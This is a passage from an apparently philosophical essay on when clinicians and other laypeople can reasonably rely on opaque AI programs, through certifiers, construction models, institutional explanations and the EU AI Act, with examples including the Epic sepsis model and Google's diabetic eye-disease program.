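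A person who uses these tests relies on her own judgement to decide whom to defer to. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and then believing them on their authority. Preemptionists can ease the tension by distinguishing evidence about the program, such as its record, from evidence about the patient, such as his temperature. Someone who defers to the program has to set aside only the evidence about the patient. But the distinction isn't always clear. If the program predicts that a patient who is walking around and joking will soon die, the sight of him is evidence about both the patient and the program.

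### Certifiers and what they would need

The remaining test is the judgement of people who assess expertise. Patients can use this test for doctors because medical boards grant and revoke licences. Schmidt and Blatt argue that computational reliabilism needs a similar test for machines, and that Durán and Formanek overlooked this. Durán and Formanek count expert knowledge as evidence of reliability, but a layperson can't easily tell which experts to believe. Schmidt and Blatt want institutions, which they call *certifiers*, to assess systems by recognised standards, and other experts to monitor the certifiers.

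Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a rescue robot that maps radiation. Hundreds of developers may have worked on its software, and a police officer can't find out how carefully each of them tested it, but she can find out whether a certifier approved the robot. Schmidt and Blatt also want certification for the training that teaches officers the limits of the map, because an officer's own understanding affects how often she forms true beliefs.

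To do this work, a certifier needs what Schmidt and Blatt call a *construction model*. The developers would list the system's main parts and how they interact, other important design choices, the problems they expect in particular uses and what they have done about them. The model is meant to show where errors could come from and what kind they might be, not to explain fully how the system reaches its outputs. For the guidance software on Ariane 5, it could have listed the size of the number format. Schmidt and Blatt add that certifiers should sometimes use other methods too, such as trials like those for new medicines.

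Theunissen and Browning argue that neither an accuracy score nor a heat map gives a clinician enough reason to rely on a program, and that she also needs an *institutional explanation*. This would tell her what the developers wanted the program to do, how they worked with clinicians, which patients they tested it on and how they plan to keep checking it. In a comparison they borrow from Helen Nissenbaum, a patient accepts a surgical consent form because she already trusts the institution of medicine, with its long training, certificates and professional codes.

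Their example of Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease shows why an accuracy score isn't enough. The program was about 90% accurate on clear, well-lit and properly centred pictures. In real clinics, many pictures were blurred or dark, and the program did much worse on these or couldn't read them at all, which made extra work for the nurses. A clinician who knew what kind of pictures the developers had used could have predicted this.

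An explanation can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a program from Epic to predict which patients would get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this may have been defensible when physicians knew very little about the disease. Eight months later, the virus and the people catching it had changed and physicians had learned a great deal, so it was no longer reasonable to keep using the program without an independent test. Theunissen and Browning therefore want developers to say in advance when they will audit a system again.

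They also tell of a patient whose cancer had gone after gruelling chemotherapy. Her clinicians pressed her to have another round because a program predicted it would make the cancer less likely to return. They couldn't tell her what data the program had learned from, which cancers it was best at or when anyone had last evaluated it. This is a single anecdote, but it shows what information the clinicians needed to answer her, none of which requires anyone to follow the program's computation.

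European law already requires some documentation of this kind. Schmidt and Blatt point to Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. These companies must document how they trained and tested a model and how it performed in evaluations, and must give this documentation to regulators on request. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that build it into their own products. But the companies write the documentation themselves, and Article 53 doesn't require outside testing. It also doesn't cover a program that only predicts sepsis, or require anyone to give the documentation to a physician.

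Independent evaluation is still patchy in 2026. The outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model came only after hospitals had adopted it widely, OpenAI audited the coding benchmark on which its own models competed, and METR's study of AI-written code had only four reviewers. These evaluations were valuable, but none of the evaluators could have stopped anyone from using a product that did badly. Ross lists several bodies that are developing standards for AI, including the engineers' organisation IEEE, but leaves open what a successful system of credentials would look like.

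### Does certification only move the dependence elsewhere?

The obvious objection is that the physician can't check the certifier either. Theunissen and Browning repeat Durán and Jongsma's point that explaining one program with another only moves the opacity, but one could say something similar about institutional explanations, which replace her dependence on a program with dependence on an organisation. Human credentials sometimes fail, as they did with Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist.

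Certification shifts the physician's dependence to the certifier, whose errors can be easier to find. Suppose a certifier has approved 200 programs, and hospitals later discover that 20 of them are unreliable. A physician then knows that about one approved program in ten is unreliable, and she can use that figure for a program she has never seen. She could not have learned it from the one program on her own ward. The people who work for the certifier can also explain their decisions and lose their positions if they make bad ones. This partly answers Koskinen's worry that nobody can answer for an opaque system, since the certifier can answer for the tests even if not for the computation. The physician doesn't need to know how the certifier or the program works if she has good evidence that the certificates are accurate.

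This reply depends on somebody finding the 20 bad programs and being free to say so. Schmidt and Blatt therefore limit their claim mainly to liberal democracies. They think trusting certifiers is unlikely to be reasonable in a country where people can't publicly criticise them. Even in a free country, if nobody follows up the patients whom the approved programs cleared, a certifier's reputation can differ from its accuracy, just as a program's can.

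Certifiers also need time to build a track record. Ross notes that people trust the institutions that license human experts because of a long history of success, and that AI has nothing comparable. She tentatively suggests that the number of epochs (passes through the training data) in a model's training might stand in for the passage of time. But counting epochs measures how long a model has trained, not how well its certifiers spot bad models. People can learn that only by seeing whether approved systems succeed or fail in use.

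Another drawback is that a certifier's mistakes spread to everyone who relies on it. If each of 300 hospitals tests a program for itself, a few may wrongly approve it, but the others will probably notice the problem. If they all rely on one certifier and it wrongly approves the program, they will all be wrong. A second certifier would help if it didn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose each certifier wrongly approves 10% of unreliable programs. If their errors are independent, both will approve only 1% of unreliable programs. But if both rely on the same construction model, and the company left a problem out of it, the figure could be close to 10%. The second certifier would add much more if it ran its own trial on patients the company didn't choose.
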